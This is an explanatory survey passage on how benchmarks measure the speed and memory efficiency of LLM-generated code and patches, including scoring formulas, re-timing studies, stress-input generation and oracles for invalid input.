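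p = (max(R) − r) / (max(R) − min(R))

If r is outside the range of R, the formula uses the nearest end of the range, so p is always between 0 and 1. A program that fails a test scores 0. The average score over all tasks and generated programs is called Beyond.

Du and colleagues describe Beyond as based on percentiles, and *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026), which still uses Mercury to evaluate a new model, does the same. But the formula measures where a program's running time falls on a scale from the slowest solution (0) to the fastest (1), so one very slow solution can give mediocre code a high score. Suppose five people's solutions take 100, 110, 120, 130 and 1,000 milliseconds, and a generated program takes 200. The program is faster than only 20% of the solutions, but its score is (1,000 − 200) / 900, or 0.89.

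The best models in the original study passed about 65% of the tasks and scored below 50% on Beyond. If a model's correct code always matched the fastest human solution, its Beyond score would equal its pass rate.

EvalPerf compares each program with groups of solutions written by LLMs. Liu and colleagues took tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and sampled 50 solutions per task from each of 21 open models. For each task, an LLM wrote an input generator with an adjustable scale, which the researchers doubled until a correct solution took 20 seconds or used 16 gigabytes of memory. For a function that tests whether a number is prime, the generator has to produce large primes, because the function stops at once when given an even number.

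They then sorted the correct solutions from slowest to fastest by instruction count and started a new cluster wherever the count dropped by more than 20% + √(10,000 / t), where t is the slower solution's instruction count. This threshold is 30% at a million instructions and falls towards 20% for longer runs. They kept the 121 tasks whose solutions formed at least four clusters.

The slowest solution in each cluster represents it. A representative's cumulative ratio is the share of all solutions that are in its cluster or a slower one. A new program's differential performance score (DPS) is the highest cumulative ratio among the representatives it beats, or 0 if it beats none. A normalised version, DPS_norm, counts clusters instead of solutions.

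Here is an invented example for one task:

| Cluster | Share of solutions | Cumulative ratio | Instructions of the slowest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50 million |
| 2 | 30% | 80% | 20 million |
| 3 | 15% | 95% | 8 million |
| 4 | 5% | 100% | 2 million |

A new program that takes 5 million instructions beats the representatives of clusters 1, 2 and 3. Its DPS is 95%, and its DPS_norm is 3/4, or 75%.

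Scores of this kind vary little between machines. Liu and colleagues scored three models' code on four computers, from desktops to a server, and each model's average score varied by 0.4% at most. GPT-4 Turbo had a DPS of about 90 and a DPS_norm of about 80. Asking models for fast code did not reliably improve their scores. In 4 of 12 comparisons within a model family, the larger model did noticeably worse.

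The main weakness of DPS is that its comparison group is fixed. A score of 100% means only that a program is at least as fast as the best solutions from open models of early 2024, so a current model that routinely finds better algorithms would get the same score.

### ENAMEL: levels, weights and timed-out runs

A large input makes slow programs time out, but they then all get the same score, however slow they are. ENAMEL, the benchmark in *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), avoids this by testing each program on several levels of increasingly large input under one time limit. It uses 142 of HumanEval's 164 problems, leaving out those too trivial to time. A human expert wrote a fast reference solution for each problem and strengthened the test generators.

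For problem 55, which asks for the n-th Fibonacci number, level 0 checks correctness with n up to 10. Level 1 goes up to 30, which a simple loop can handle but the naive recursive version can't. Levels 2 and 3 go up to 9,000 and 10,000 to distinguish between two fast algorithms that need only about log n steps. The time limit is a fixed multiple of the reference solution's longest time, so a simple loop over 9,000 numbers can time out even though it takes only about a millisecond in Python.

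When a benchmark stops a program at the time limit T, all anyone learns is that it needs at least T. Statisticians call such a measurement right-censored. Recording it as T makes the program look faster than it is, and by an unknown amount. Qiu and colleagues' score avoids the problem because it is 0 for any time of T or more. For level l, with t_l the program's slowest time on that level's tests and t*_l the reference solution's:

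f_l = max(0, T − t_l) / (T − t*_l)

Once a program times out at one level, ENAMEL assumes that it would also time out at the higher ones. The program's score is then a weighted average over the levels:

e = (h_1 f_1 + … + h_L f_L) / (h_1 + … + h_L)

The benchmark's designers choose each hardness weight h_l. A program that gives a wrong answer scores 0. The formula doesn't cap f_l at 1, so a program faster than the expert's would score above 1.

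For a model, eff@k is the expected value of the best score among k generated programs. To estimate it, researchers generate n programs and sort their scores from lowest, e_(1), to highest, e_(n). Then:

eff@k = sum over r from k to n of [C(r − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)] × e_(r)

The fraction is the chance that the r-th lowest score is the highest in a random group of k. With scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.9, eff@2 is 1/3 × 0.2 + 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.67. The three possible pairs have best scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, which also average 0.67. If every score is 0 or 1, the formula gives pass@k.

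GPT-4 had a pass@1 of 0.831 in the original study but an eff@1 of 0.454. HumanEval's reference solutions scored 0.455 on ENAMEL, and 34 of them exceeded the time limit. On this measure, GPT-4 therefore did about as well as HumanEval's reference solutions, and much worse than an expert trying to write the fastest possible code.

### Three programs under three rules

The scoring rules can give conflicting results even for a few correct programs. The table below gives invented times, in seconds, for a reference solution and three programs on a small, a medium and a large input. The time limit is 1 second, twice the reference's longest time.

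| Program | Small input | Medium input | Large input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | Stopped at 1.0 (would take 20) |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The ratio is each program's total time divided by the reference's total of 0.8 seconds, with B's stopped run counted as 1 second. The ENAMEL score in this example uses hardness weights of 1, 2 and 3, which are also invented. Program C, for example, gets (1 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.78 on the small input, 0.75 on the medium one and 0.60 on the large one. Its score is (0.78 + 2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.60) / 6 = 0.68.

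| Program | Timeout | Ratio to reference (lower is better) | ENAMEL score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 2.38 | 0.38 |
| B | Fail | 1.63 | 0.50 |
| C | Pass | 1.75 | 0.68 |

Under the timeout, A and C tie and B comes last. Under the ratio, B comes first. Under ENAMEL's rule, C comes first, then B, then A.

B ranks first on the ratio only because its stopped run is counted as 1 second. With the true time of 20 seconds, its ratio would be 25.4, by far the worst. EffiBench measures only programs that pass every test, which could remove B from the average. B's author would then lose a point on pass@1 but take no penalty on speed.

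ENAMEL's ranking depends on the weights. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 favour small inputs and move B into first place, with 0.83 to C's 0.74. Neither set of weights is wrong, and someone who processes only small inputs should prefer B.

Now suppose every program runs on a machine half as fast. If the limit stays at 1 second, A and C also fail. Their ratios do not change, and neither do the ENAMEL scores, provided someone times the reference solution again on the slower machine and sets the limit from that time.

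### Memory and other languages

Faster code often uses more memory. On a list of 10,000 different integers, the set version of has_duplicate builds a set that takes up about half a megabyte in ordinary Python, while the nested loops need almost no extra memory. The set version would therefore score better on speed but worse on memory.

EffiBench measures both peak and total memory, again as ratios to the reference solution. Peak memory is the most that the program uses at any moment. Total memory also takes into account how long the program holds memory, so a slow program can have a high total even if it never uses much at once. In the original study, GPT-4's code had 6.36 times the total memory use of the reference solutions, partly because it ran longer.

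*BEST*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measures time and memory together. Each of its 440 tasks has subtasks with different resource limits, and experts supplied reference solutions that balance speed and memory differently. The benchmark's score, dual@k, combines both kinds of efficiency. The 50 models tested often struggled to write efficient code, and were weakest at saving memory.

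Most of these benchmarks use only Python. *EffiBench-X* (2025) covers Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Ruby and Go. The best of the 26 models it tested, Qwen3-32B, reached about 62% of the efficiency of human experts. Kadam notes that the gap was larger in Java, C++ and Go than in the other three languages. A model's speed score in Python is therefore a poor guide to its score in C++, which people often choose for speed.

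Raw running times can't be compared across languages. In one task that Rua and colleagues used, the typical Python solution took about 51 times as long as the typical C++ solution. Ranking models by raw time on a mixture of languages would mostly favor those that wrote more C++. Rua and colleagues avoid this by comparing two programs only when they solve the same problem in the same language.

### Scores for current models

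*EffiPair* (2026) still uses the older benchmarks EvalPerf, Mercury and ENAMEL to test a way of making generated code more efficient, with recent models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The widest comparison of current models is PerfArena, which Rua and colleagues completed on November 4, 2026. It covers 13 models and seven programming languages, with 99 LeetCode problems and 10 longer, computation-heavy programs. Each model wrote one program for each problem in each language, and the researchers measured the running time, peak memory and energy use of the 9,455 correct programs.

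PerfArena ranks models from head-to-head comparisons. Whenever two models both solve a problem in the same language, the faster program wins, and differences within the measurement noise count as ties. On the LeetCode problems, that means times within 1.7% of each other. A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, then gives each model a strength s such that:

chance that model i beats model j = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

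OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, and it was the only model that no other model significantly beat on time, memory or energy. The other models' programs took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's on the LeetCode problems and 1.2 to 3.6 times as long on the longer programs. Twelve of the 13 models solved more than 90% of the LeetCode tasks, so the speed comparison distinguishes models with similar pass rates.

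On the LeetCode problems, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the fastest code in Python and PHP, and GPT-6 Astra did in the other five languages. Price did not reliably predict how fast the code ran. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 cost more than twice as much per correct LeetCode solution as GPT-6 Astra, but their code was no faster. These results partly agree with Kadam's finding that more capable models do not write more efficient code, although in PerfArena the cheapest models lagged on the longer programs.

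PerfArena's ratios compare current models with each other rather than with people, because Rua and colleagues found no set of human-written reference solutions that fitted all their problems and languages. GPT-4's ratio of 3.12 on EffiBench was relative to human code, so the drop from 3.12 to 1.6 or less is not evidence of progress.

The gaps between models also depend on the choice of problems. Rua and colleagues started with 1,973 LeetCode problems and filtered out more than half, because their solutions ran too quickly to time or because fast and slow solutions barely differed. From the rest, they kept those with the widest spread between fast and slow submissions. The differences between models would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) questions the benchmarks themselves by testing whether the solutions they present as fast are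 measurably faster than their ordinary ones.

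## Whether speed tests can tell fast code from slow

Some speed benchmarks include an ordinary and a faster correct solution for each task, so it is easy to check whether they can tell fast code from slow. If the faster solution does not beat the ordinary one on the benchmark's own inputs, the benchmark is unlikely to distinguish a model's fast code either. If all models then appear to write equally fast code, that may only mean the inputs were too small.

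This check is easy to pass because it compares two solutions whose speeds differ a hundredfold. The gaps between current models in PerfArena were far smaller.

### Re-timing 1,538 pairs of solutions

In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (July 2026), Le, Xu and colleagues applied this check to four Python benchmarks: EffiBench, ENAMEL, EvalPerf and Mercury. For each of 1,538 tasks, they ran the ordinary solution and the fast one 30 times each on an otherwise idle desktop computer. The benchmarks' designers ran each solution once for EffiBench and Mercury, five times for EvalPerf and six times for ENAMEL.

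Le and colleagues compared the two sets of timings with the Mann–Whitney U test. With 30 runs of each solution, there are 900 pairs of one fast-solution run and one ordinary-solution run. The test counts the pairs in which the fast solution took less time. It gives a p-value, the probability of a count at least that high if the two solutions were equally fast. The researchers treated a p-value below 0.05 as a significant improvement.

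They also computed an effect size, Cliff's delta:

delta = (pairs the fast solution wins − pairs it loses) / all pairs

If the fast solution wins 700 of the 900 pairs and loses 200, delta is 0.56, which counts as "large" because it is at least 0.474. Delta measures how consistently one solution is faster, not by how much, so a program that is 1% faster in every pair scores 1, the same as one that is a hundred times faster.

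| Benchmark | Tasks | Fast solution significantly faster | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |
| ENAMEL | 164 | 11 | 6.7% |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 16 | 13.6% |
| Mercury | 256 | 11 | 4.3% |
| All four | 1,538 | 94 | 6.11% |

Even on the 94 tasks with a significant improvement, the fast solutions were on average only 6.6% to 27.1% faster, depending on the benchmark.

At a threshold of 0.05, about 77 of the 1,538 tasks would come out as significant even if the two solutions in every pair were equally fast. But these false positives would nearly always have small or medium effect sizes, and 92 of the 94 significant results had large ones, so those 92 are almost certainly real.

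Only two results had smaller effects, which is odd because chance alone should have produced dozens if most pairs were evenly matched. Probably many of the supposedly fast solutions were slower than the ordinary ones. The test detects only improvements, so a task with a slower solution is counted as having no significant difference. Le and colleagues also counted a task this way if the supposedly fast solution failed tests that the ordinary one passed, or if a run exceeded the 300-second limit.

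### Why so few fast solutions came out ahead

To find the cause, Le and colleagues read the code of 308 pairs sampled from the 1,444 without a significant improvement. Two of the researchers labelled every pair independently and agreed almost perfectly.

In 99 of the 308 pairs, they found no change that should affect speed. The two solutions were identical in 15 pairs. In another 80, the fast version only renamed variables, reordered conditions or otherwise tidied the code. In the last four, it replaced a hand-written loop with a built-in function such as `sum`. Those four are debatable, because Python's built-in functions run as compiled code and are usually faster than a hand-written loop on a long list.

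The other 209 pairs did contain a change that should make the code faster. In 183, the fast solution used a different algorithm, and in 26 it used a different data structure, such as a set in place of a list. Le and colleagues say the test inputs were too small to show the difference.

Their main example is problem 40 of HumanEval, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution tries every group of three, so its running time grows with the cube of the list's length. The fast solution goes through pairs and uses a set to remember which third number would complete each sum, so its running time grows with the square. The longest list in the tests has six numbers, so the ordinary solution checks at most 20 groups. The fast one takes at most 14 steps, but each step takes longer because it uses the set. On a list of 1,000 numbers with no such group, the ordinary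 solution would make 166,167,000 checks and the fast one would take 499,499 steps.

Le and colleagues then had two LLMs, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, label the remaining 1,136 pairs. On the hand-labelled pairs, the models' labels had matched the researchers' fairly well, though less closely than the two researchers' labels matched each other. Both models labelled about three quarters of the remaining pairs as containing a change that could affect speed.

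### Which tests Le and colleagues ran

Le and colleagues almost certainly timed the solutions in their ENAMEL result on HumanEval's correctness tests, so the result is probably not evidence about ENAMEL's own inputs. They list 164 tasks, which is the size of the full HumanEval, while ENAMEL has only 142 problems. Their example, problem 40, also suggests this. Qiu and colleagues use the same problem to show how large inputs can make a problem hard, and their expert's solution uses the same set-based method as the fast solution in Le and colleagues' example. But the longest list in Le and colleagues' example has only six numbers, which does not fit ENAMEL's levels of increasingly large inputs. It does fit HumanEval, whose longest test list for this problem is [2, 4, -5, 3, 9, 7].

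ENAMEL's own inputs separate fast code from ordinary code. They caused 34 HumanEval reference solutions and 27 HumanEval+ reference solutions to time out.

The EvalPerf figure may have the same problem. Le and colleagues' example is a function that counts how often each element occurs in a list of lists. They note that the tests contain only small lists, which does not fit EvalPerf's method of enlarging inputs until a solution becomes slow. They also describe EvalPerf's fast solutions as human-optimised, whereas Liu and colleagues took them from LLMs.

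Almost two thirds of the tasks come from EffiBench, and for these the comparison is backwards. EffiBench supplies one human-written solution per task, which is meant to be the fast one. Le and colleagues treated it as the ordinary solution and used code by GPT-3.5 Turbo as the fast one. In the original EffiBench study, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's code took more than three times as long as the human solutions. It is therefore unsurprising that this code rarely proved faster, and the result is not evidence against EffiBench's inputs.

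Without EffiBench, the fast solution was significantly faster on 38 of 538 tasks, or 7.1%, so the overall figure hardly changes. But of the other three benchmarks, only Mercury's figure clearly applies to the benchmark as its designers built it. The study is stronger evidence that ordinary correctness tests are too light to measure speed. This matters because some researchers have used them to do so. Qiu and colleagues point to a 2024 study that timed code on HumanEval's existing tests.

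### How to make a stress input

EvalPerf and COFFE both have an LLM write code that generates the large inputs. EvalPerf's prompt shows the model a correct solution, then works through the input format, how the running time grows, and what kind of input would be slow before asking for the generator. For the prime-number function, the example generator starts at the requested size and counts down until it reaches a prime. Liu and colleagues sampled 16 generators per task and discarded those that did not work.

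EvalPerf's rule that a task's solutions must form at least four clusters is a version of the validity check. Liu and colleagues had enough correct solutions for 342 tasks. Only 25 of these met the rule with the most demanding tests already in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and 121 met it with the generated inputs. For some of the others, such as adding two numbers, no input could separate the solutions well enough.

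A program's running time depends on more than the size of its input. A simple version of quicksort, a common sorting method, needs about 50 million comparisons to sort 10,000 numbers in reverse order, but fewer than 200,000 if the same numbers are shuffled. Yang and colleagues give an example from a programming contest, where a program receives whole numbers a, b and c and has to decide whether a·x + b·y = c has a solution in non-negative whole numbers x and y. One submitted program tries values of x and y in two nested loops. If a and b are 100 and c is 10,000, the largest values allowed, it finds x = 0, y = 100 almost at once. If a and b are 2 and c is 9,999, it has to search to the end, because the left side is always even and no solution exists.

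WEDGE, the tool that Yang and colleagues built, looks for inputs of this second kind. It works on one program at a time:

1. It runs the program on existing tests and picks two similar inputs, one of which takes far more processor instructions than the other.
2. It records how often each line of the program runs on each of the two inputs.
3. An LLM compares these counts and writes performance constraints, which are conditions on the program's variables that make it slow. For quicksort, one constraint might be that the list is in reverse order. The LLM then adds code to the program that checks whether each constraint holds.
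4. A fuzzer, which is a tool that makes many small changes to inputs and keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code, runs on the modified program for an hour. The added checks count as new parts of the code, so the fuzzer favours inputs that satisfy the constraints.
5. A separate program, also written by an LLM, filters out inputs that break the rules of the task.

The LLM therefore only has to identify what makes a particular line slow, and the fuzzer finds an input that produces that condition. Yang and colleagues found that programs ran 38.6 times slower, measured in instructions, on inputs that satisfied the constraints than on inputs that did not.

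WEDGE takes a lot of resources and does not work on every problem. It produced tests for 207 of the 300 contest problems that Yang and colleagues selected. Its inputs also target the weaknesses of one program, but a benchmark has to compare programs with different weaknesses. A fair benchmark would need to pool inputs aimed at several solutions.

Le and colleagues used a different method, with three LLM agents. The first reads the task and the ordinary solution and writes ten tests intended to make inefficient code run for a long time. The system then runs the tests on the ordinary solution. If any fail, a second agent uses the error messages to work out why, and a third repairs the failing tests. The system repeats this a limited number of times, then discards any test that still fails.

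### What larger inputs changed

The agents' tests covered 1,345 tasks, made up of the 209 pairs in which the researchers had found a change that should affect speed and the 1,136 they had not read. The fast solution was significantly faster on 323 of these tasks with tests by DeepSeek-V3.1 and on 342 with tests by GPT-4o. One EffiBench task is to find the longest stretch of a string with no repeated letter. The longest string in the original tests had 10 letters, while one of the generated tests used "ab" repeated 500,000 times, which was long enough to show the difference in speed.

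The gains were largest on the ENAMEL tasks, where DeepSeek-V3.1's tests separated 86 of 138 pairs. Because the solutions were the same as before, this supports the idea that HumanEval's inputs had been too small to show the difference.

Le and colleagues also tried COFFE's method on the same 1,345 tasks, and it separated fast code from slow on only 27 of them with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 6 with GPT-4o. The gap is large, but Le and colleagues were comparing COFFE's method with their own.

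Even with larger inputs, the tests did not distinguish fast code from slow on most tasks. Adding GPT-4o's 342 tasks to the original 94 gives 436, or 28% of the total. More than half of the 209 pairs with a promising change showed no significant improvement on the new tests.

The new tests made a bigger difference to how models compared. Le and colleagues had three models write their own solutions, and counted the tasks on which each model's code was significantly faster than the ordinary solution:

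| Model | Original tests | DeepSeek-V3.1's tests | GPT-4o's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 (9.8%) | 680 (44.2%) | 698 (45.4%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 96 (6.2%) | 396 (25.7%) | 402 (26.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 (5.2%) | 274 (17.8%) | 262 (17.0%) |

The three models ranked in the same order on the new tests as on the original ones, but the gaps between them were much wider. On the original tests, code from all three models seemed hardly ever faster than the ordinary solutions. On the new tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's code was faster than the ordinary solutions on almost half of the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's on about a sixth.

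These figures probably make all three models look better than they are. The first agent wrote its tests after reading the ordinary solution, so the inputs target that solution's weaknesses rather than those of the models' code. The counts also include only wins, so a task on which Claude's code was ten times slower than the ordinary solution would look the same as a tie.

### How a bad generator misleads

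Generated tests can be wrong as well as too easy. *Green Code or Costly Code?* (2026), a study of the energy used in optimising code with LLMs, found defects that prevented correct execution in 122 of EffiBench's 1,000 problems. All of them came from the tests, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated. Some tests required results in a particular order when any order was correct, and others contained wrong expected answers. Some compared the memory addresses of objects, which can change from one run to the next. In a few cases, the model had produced no usable tests.

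Such defects can also distort speed scores. EffiBench times only programs that pass every test, so a wrong expected answer removes correct programs from the average. Any program passes an empty test, which takes almost no time to run.

Random inputs can hide slow code even when they are large and valid. Suppose a program has to find a string of 1,000 letters in a text of a million. The simplest method tries every position in the text and compares letters until it finds a mismatch. In random text, the mismatch usually comes at the first or second letter, so the search takes little more than a million comparisons. If the text is all a's and the string is 999 a's followed by a b, the search takes about a billion. Qiu and colleagues found that the generated tests in EffiBench and Mercury were mostly random and so could not expose inefficient methods like this one. They had a human expert add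 worst-case inputs to ENAMEL.

The agents in Le and colleagues' method sometimes tested the wrong function. In one task, the ordinary solution does most of its computation in a helper function, and the agent wrote tests that called the helper directly. The fast solution has no helper, so the tests could not run on it. Under the method's rules, a failure like this counts as no improvement.

### Speed benchmarks built from real projects

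When professional programmers make code faster, they mostly work on large existing programs. Three recent benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, test this skill with changes that developers made to speed up open-source projects. An agent, meaning an LLM that can edit files and run commands over many steps, receives the project as it was before the change and produces a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The benchmark runs tests to check that the patch has not broken anything. It then times the project with and without the patch and compares the result with that of the reference patch, which is the developer's own change.

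According to *GSO* (2025), each of its tasks also includes a script that builds the project, and the reference patch sets the speed to reach. The three benchmarks differ mainly in what they time and in the rule a reference patch had to meet before its task could enter the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What it times | Rule for including a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102, from 10 projects | Performance tests written by an LLM | Every selected test runs at least 1.2 times as fast (1.1 for tasks with few tests) |
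| SWE-Perf | 140, from 9 projects | The project's existing unit tests | A statistically supported gain of more than 5%, over 20 repeats |
| SWE-fficiency | 498, from 9 projects | One script per task | The time saved is more than twice the standard deviation of the patched version's times |

*SWE-Opt* (2026), which presents a newer benchmark of this type, criticises all three. SWE-Perf's unit tests were never meant to measure speed. SWE-fficiency's single script cannot show whether a patch also helps on other inputs. GSO combines results from different inputs into one score, which can hide that a patch makes the code faster on some input sizes and slower on others. None of the three measures memory use.

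### How the project benchmarks score a patch

GSO counts a patch as a success if it is correct and achieves at least 95% of the speedup of the developer's reference patch. The score is the percentage of tasks with a successful patch, so a patch that achieves 90% of that speedup does not raise the score.

SWE-fficiency gives partial credit by scoring each task as the speedup from the agent's patch divided by the speedup from the reference patch, so a ratio of 1 means the two are equally fast. It treats a patch that breaks something as if the agent had changed nothing. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratios, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/ratio, with any ratio below 0.001 counted as 0.001.

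The harmonic mean is very sensitive to the worst results. Suppose an agent matches the developer on 497 of the 498 tasks. On the last one, the developer made the code 1,000 times faster and the agent's patch fails, so the ratio is 0.001. The score is then 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examined how much this matters in practice. They collected the public results up to April 30, 2026 for eight models that appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, all running in the same agent software, OpenHands. SWE-Perf had no comparable public results. They also recalculated the SWE-fficiency scores with the lowest ratio set at 0.5, which limits the damage a single task can do:

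| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency | SWE-fficiency, ratios raised to at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.18% | 0.155 | 0.952 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.45% | 0.148 | 0.944 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.47% | 0.225 | 0.904 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.63% | 0.102 | 0.888 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.71% | 0.116 | 0.767 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.80% | 0.106 | 0.818 |
| GPT-5 | 6.86% | 0.157 | 0.867 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.92% | 0.031 | 0.613 |

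GPT-5 ranks seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. With the higher minimum, six of the eight models change rank on SWE-fficiency. Claude Opus 4.5 drops from first to third, and Claude Opus 4.6 moves into first.

A model can get a low official SWE-fficiency score even if it matches the developers' speedup on a typical task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.155, although the median ratio of its speedup to the developer's was 1.006. The ten worst tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum that determines each model's score, and a single task accounts for a third of Claude Opus 4.5's sum.

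The eight models are also older than those in PerfArena, so the table does not show what the best agents can do now.

### Replaying the reference patches

Le and colleagues' check can be applied directly to these benchmarks, because a reference patch should make its project faster wherever it is run. Chen and colleagues tested all 740 reference patches on four types of Google Cloud machine, two with Intel processors and two with AMD, from generations released between 2019 and 2025. Each machine had 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. Chen's team replayed each patch three times on each type, 12 times in all, and applied each benchmark's own inclusion rule every time.

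| Benchmark | Reference patches | Ran in all 12 replays | Faster than the original code in all 12 | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 98 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 138 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 498 | 470 | 411 |

The few patches that did not run mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as missing software or data. One GSO patch relied on processor instructions that some machines lack.

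Requiring a patch to meet its rule in all twelve replays is a strict standard. If the replays were independent, a patch with a 95% chance of meeting its rule in any one replay would meet it in all twelve only 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their standard may exclude usable tasks.

This strictness probably explains much of GSO's low figure, because its rule applies to every selected test separately. A task is disqualified if just one test drops from 1.25 times as fast to 1.15 in a single replay. Even so, GSO's patches reduced running time by a median of 54%, and 91 of the 102 patches ran faster than the original code in every replay. GSO's tests can therefore usually distinguish the developer's version from the original, although many tasks do not meet its own standard on every machine.

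SWE-Perf has a more serious problem, because most of its reference patches hardly change the running time. The median reduction was 0.03%, while a typical patch's result varied between replays with a standard deviation of 1.41 percentage points. The timings were no noisier than those of the other two benchmarks, but the gains were too small to distinguish from the noise. The 0.03% is a conservative figure, because SWE-Perf reports only the part of a gain that the timings statistically support. Even so, only 48 of its 140 patches were faster than the original code in every replay.

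Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause is SWE-Perf's use of existing unit tests and a threshold of only 5%. These tests may spend almost no time in the code that the developer made faster. HumanEval's short lists cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

SWE-fficiency did best, with 411 of 498 patches meeting its rule every time. Unlike GSO's, its rule has no minimum speedup, so a patch that saves 3% of the running time qualifies if the timings vary by only 1%. The median patch, however, cut running time by 56%.

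### Reference patches as a target

A benchmark that can tell the developer's reference patch from the original code may still be unable to tell strong agents apart. Chen and colleagues took the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose reference patches had met the rule in all 12 replays, and found the best result for each task among ten public submissions. At least one submission beat the original code on 449 of the tasks, and at least one matched or beat the reference patch on 384. These figures combine ten submissions, and no single agent did this well, but they show that models from early 2026 or before could match most of the reference patches.

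On the remaining 66 tasks, the best patch typically achieved 85% of the developer's speedup on GSO and 88% on SWE-fficiency. In 32 of them, it used the same general kind of optimisation as the developer's. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents often find a useful idea but do not apply it widely or carefully enough. As agents improve, GSO's pass-or-fail score will stop distinguishing agents that match the developer from those that do much better.

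Chen and colleagues point out that these benchmarks often show the agent which code to speed up or which workload to use. An engineer usually has to work that out first by measuring where the program spends its time.

One of the newest benchmarks of this kind, *SWE-GPU-Bench* (2026), uses projects that run on graphics processors. It times a patch only if the patch passes every correctness test. It reports the change in speed for each task instead of one overall score, because the tasks measure different things, such as delay or work done per second. Some of its optimisation tasks have no workload to time, so it runs only the correctness tests on them, and a patch that makes nothing faster can still pass.

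## Checking how code handles invalid input

Task descriptions usually cover only valid input, so the oracle (the rule for whether a program passes a check) has to define the correct response to invalid input. Benchmarks differ in which response they count as correct.

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a typical case from MBPP. The function takes a list of numbers, and its reference solution divides by zero if the list is empty. A model proposed a test requiring the function to return 0 for an empty list. Of 80 different generated programs, 8 returned 0, 11 returned something else and 61 crashed. A ranking method chose this test as the most useful to show the user because it divided the programs so well. But the user answered "undefined", so the test ruled out none of them.

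### Six correct programs and four oracles

In an invented task, a function takes the price of an item in whole cents and the quantity ordered, and returns the total. If someone calls it with the string "5" as the price and 3 as the quantity, the simplest Python program returns "555", because multiplying a string by a whole number repeats it.

The table shows how four oracles would grade six programs that are all correct on valid input. The last oracle uses program A as its reference.

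| Program | Response to "5" and 3 | False-like value | `TypeError` | No crash or silent error | Same as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: `price * quantity` | "555" | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| B: `sum([price] * quantity)` | Python's own `TypeError` | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| C: type check that returns None | None | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| D: type check that raises `TypeError` | `TypeError` with a clear message | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
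| E: type check with `assert` | `AssertionError` | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| F: `int(price) * quantity` | 15 | Fail | Fail | Disputed | Fail |

HumanEval-NFR requires code to return a false-like value when its input is invalid. This rule rejects programs D and E, which both detect the bad price and stop. But it would accept a program that returned 0, although the caller might then treat the order as free.

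If the test requires a specific exception, `TypeError`, C and E fail it even though they also check the price. B passes, although it checks nothing and raises `TypeError` only because Python cannot add a string to a number.

A test can accept any behavior except a crash or a silent wrong answer. This criterion comes closest to what most users want, but it is hard to automate. B and D raise the same type of exception, so a test has to examine the message or the code to tell whether the function rejected the input deliberately or failed by accident. Someone also has to decide whether converting "5" to 5 is helpful or wrong.

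**Checking agreement with a reference implementation** doesn't require the evaluator to decide the right response to invalid input, but it treats whatever the reference does as correct. In this example, only the program that returns "555" passes.

Yang and colleagues avoid the problem in their speed tests by running every known correct program on each generated input and discarding the input if more than 5% of the results are inconsistent. They would discard the string "5", since the six programs give six different responses to it.

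### Raising an error or returning a safe value

The argument for raising an exception is that it stops the calculation close to the error's cause and can explain what was wrong with the input. If a function instead returns None or a wrong value such as "555", the caller may store it, and the program may crash much later in unrelated code, or never crash and send out a wrong bill.

One malformed record should not stop an overnight job that processes a million records, and a web page that cannot load one image should still show the text. When a dictionary key is missing in Python, square brackets raise an exception, while the `get` method returns None by default. Returning a default value such as None works well if the caller knows to check for it and cannot mistake it for a real answer.

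*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt that tells coding agents to choose how to handle invalid input based on the requirements and the project's conventions. The agent can raise a specific error, return a documented special value, move an out-of-range number to the nearest allowed one, or do nothing. If a benchmark accepts only one of these responses, an agent that follows this advice will fail whenever the task calls for a different one.

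A type system can sometimes make the handling of invalid input explicit. *TypePilot* (Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic, 2025) had models write programs in Scala, a language with strict types. Qwen2.5-Coder's first version of a function to compute an average age returned 0.0 for an empty list and accepted negative ages. TypePilot then had the model list the code's weaknesses and rewrite it using types. The new version accepted only ages from 0 to 120 and returned an optional number, so the caller had to handle the case where there was no average.

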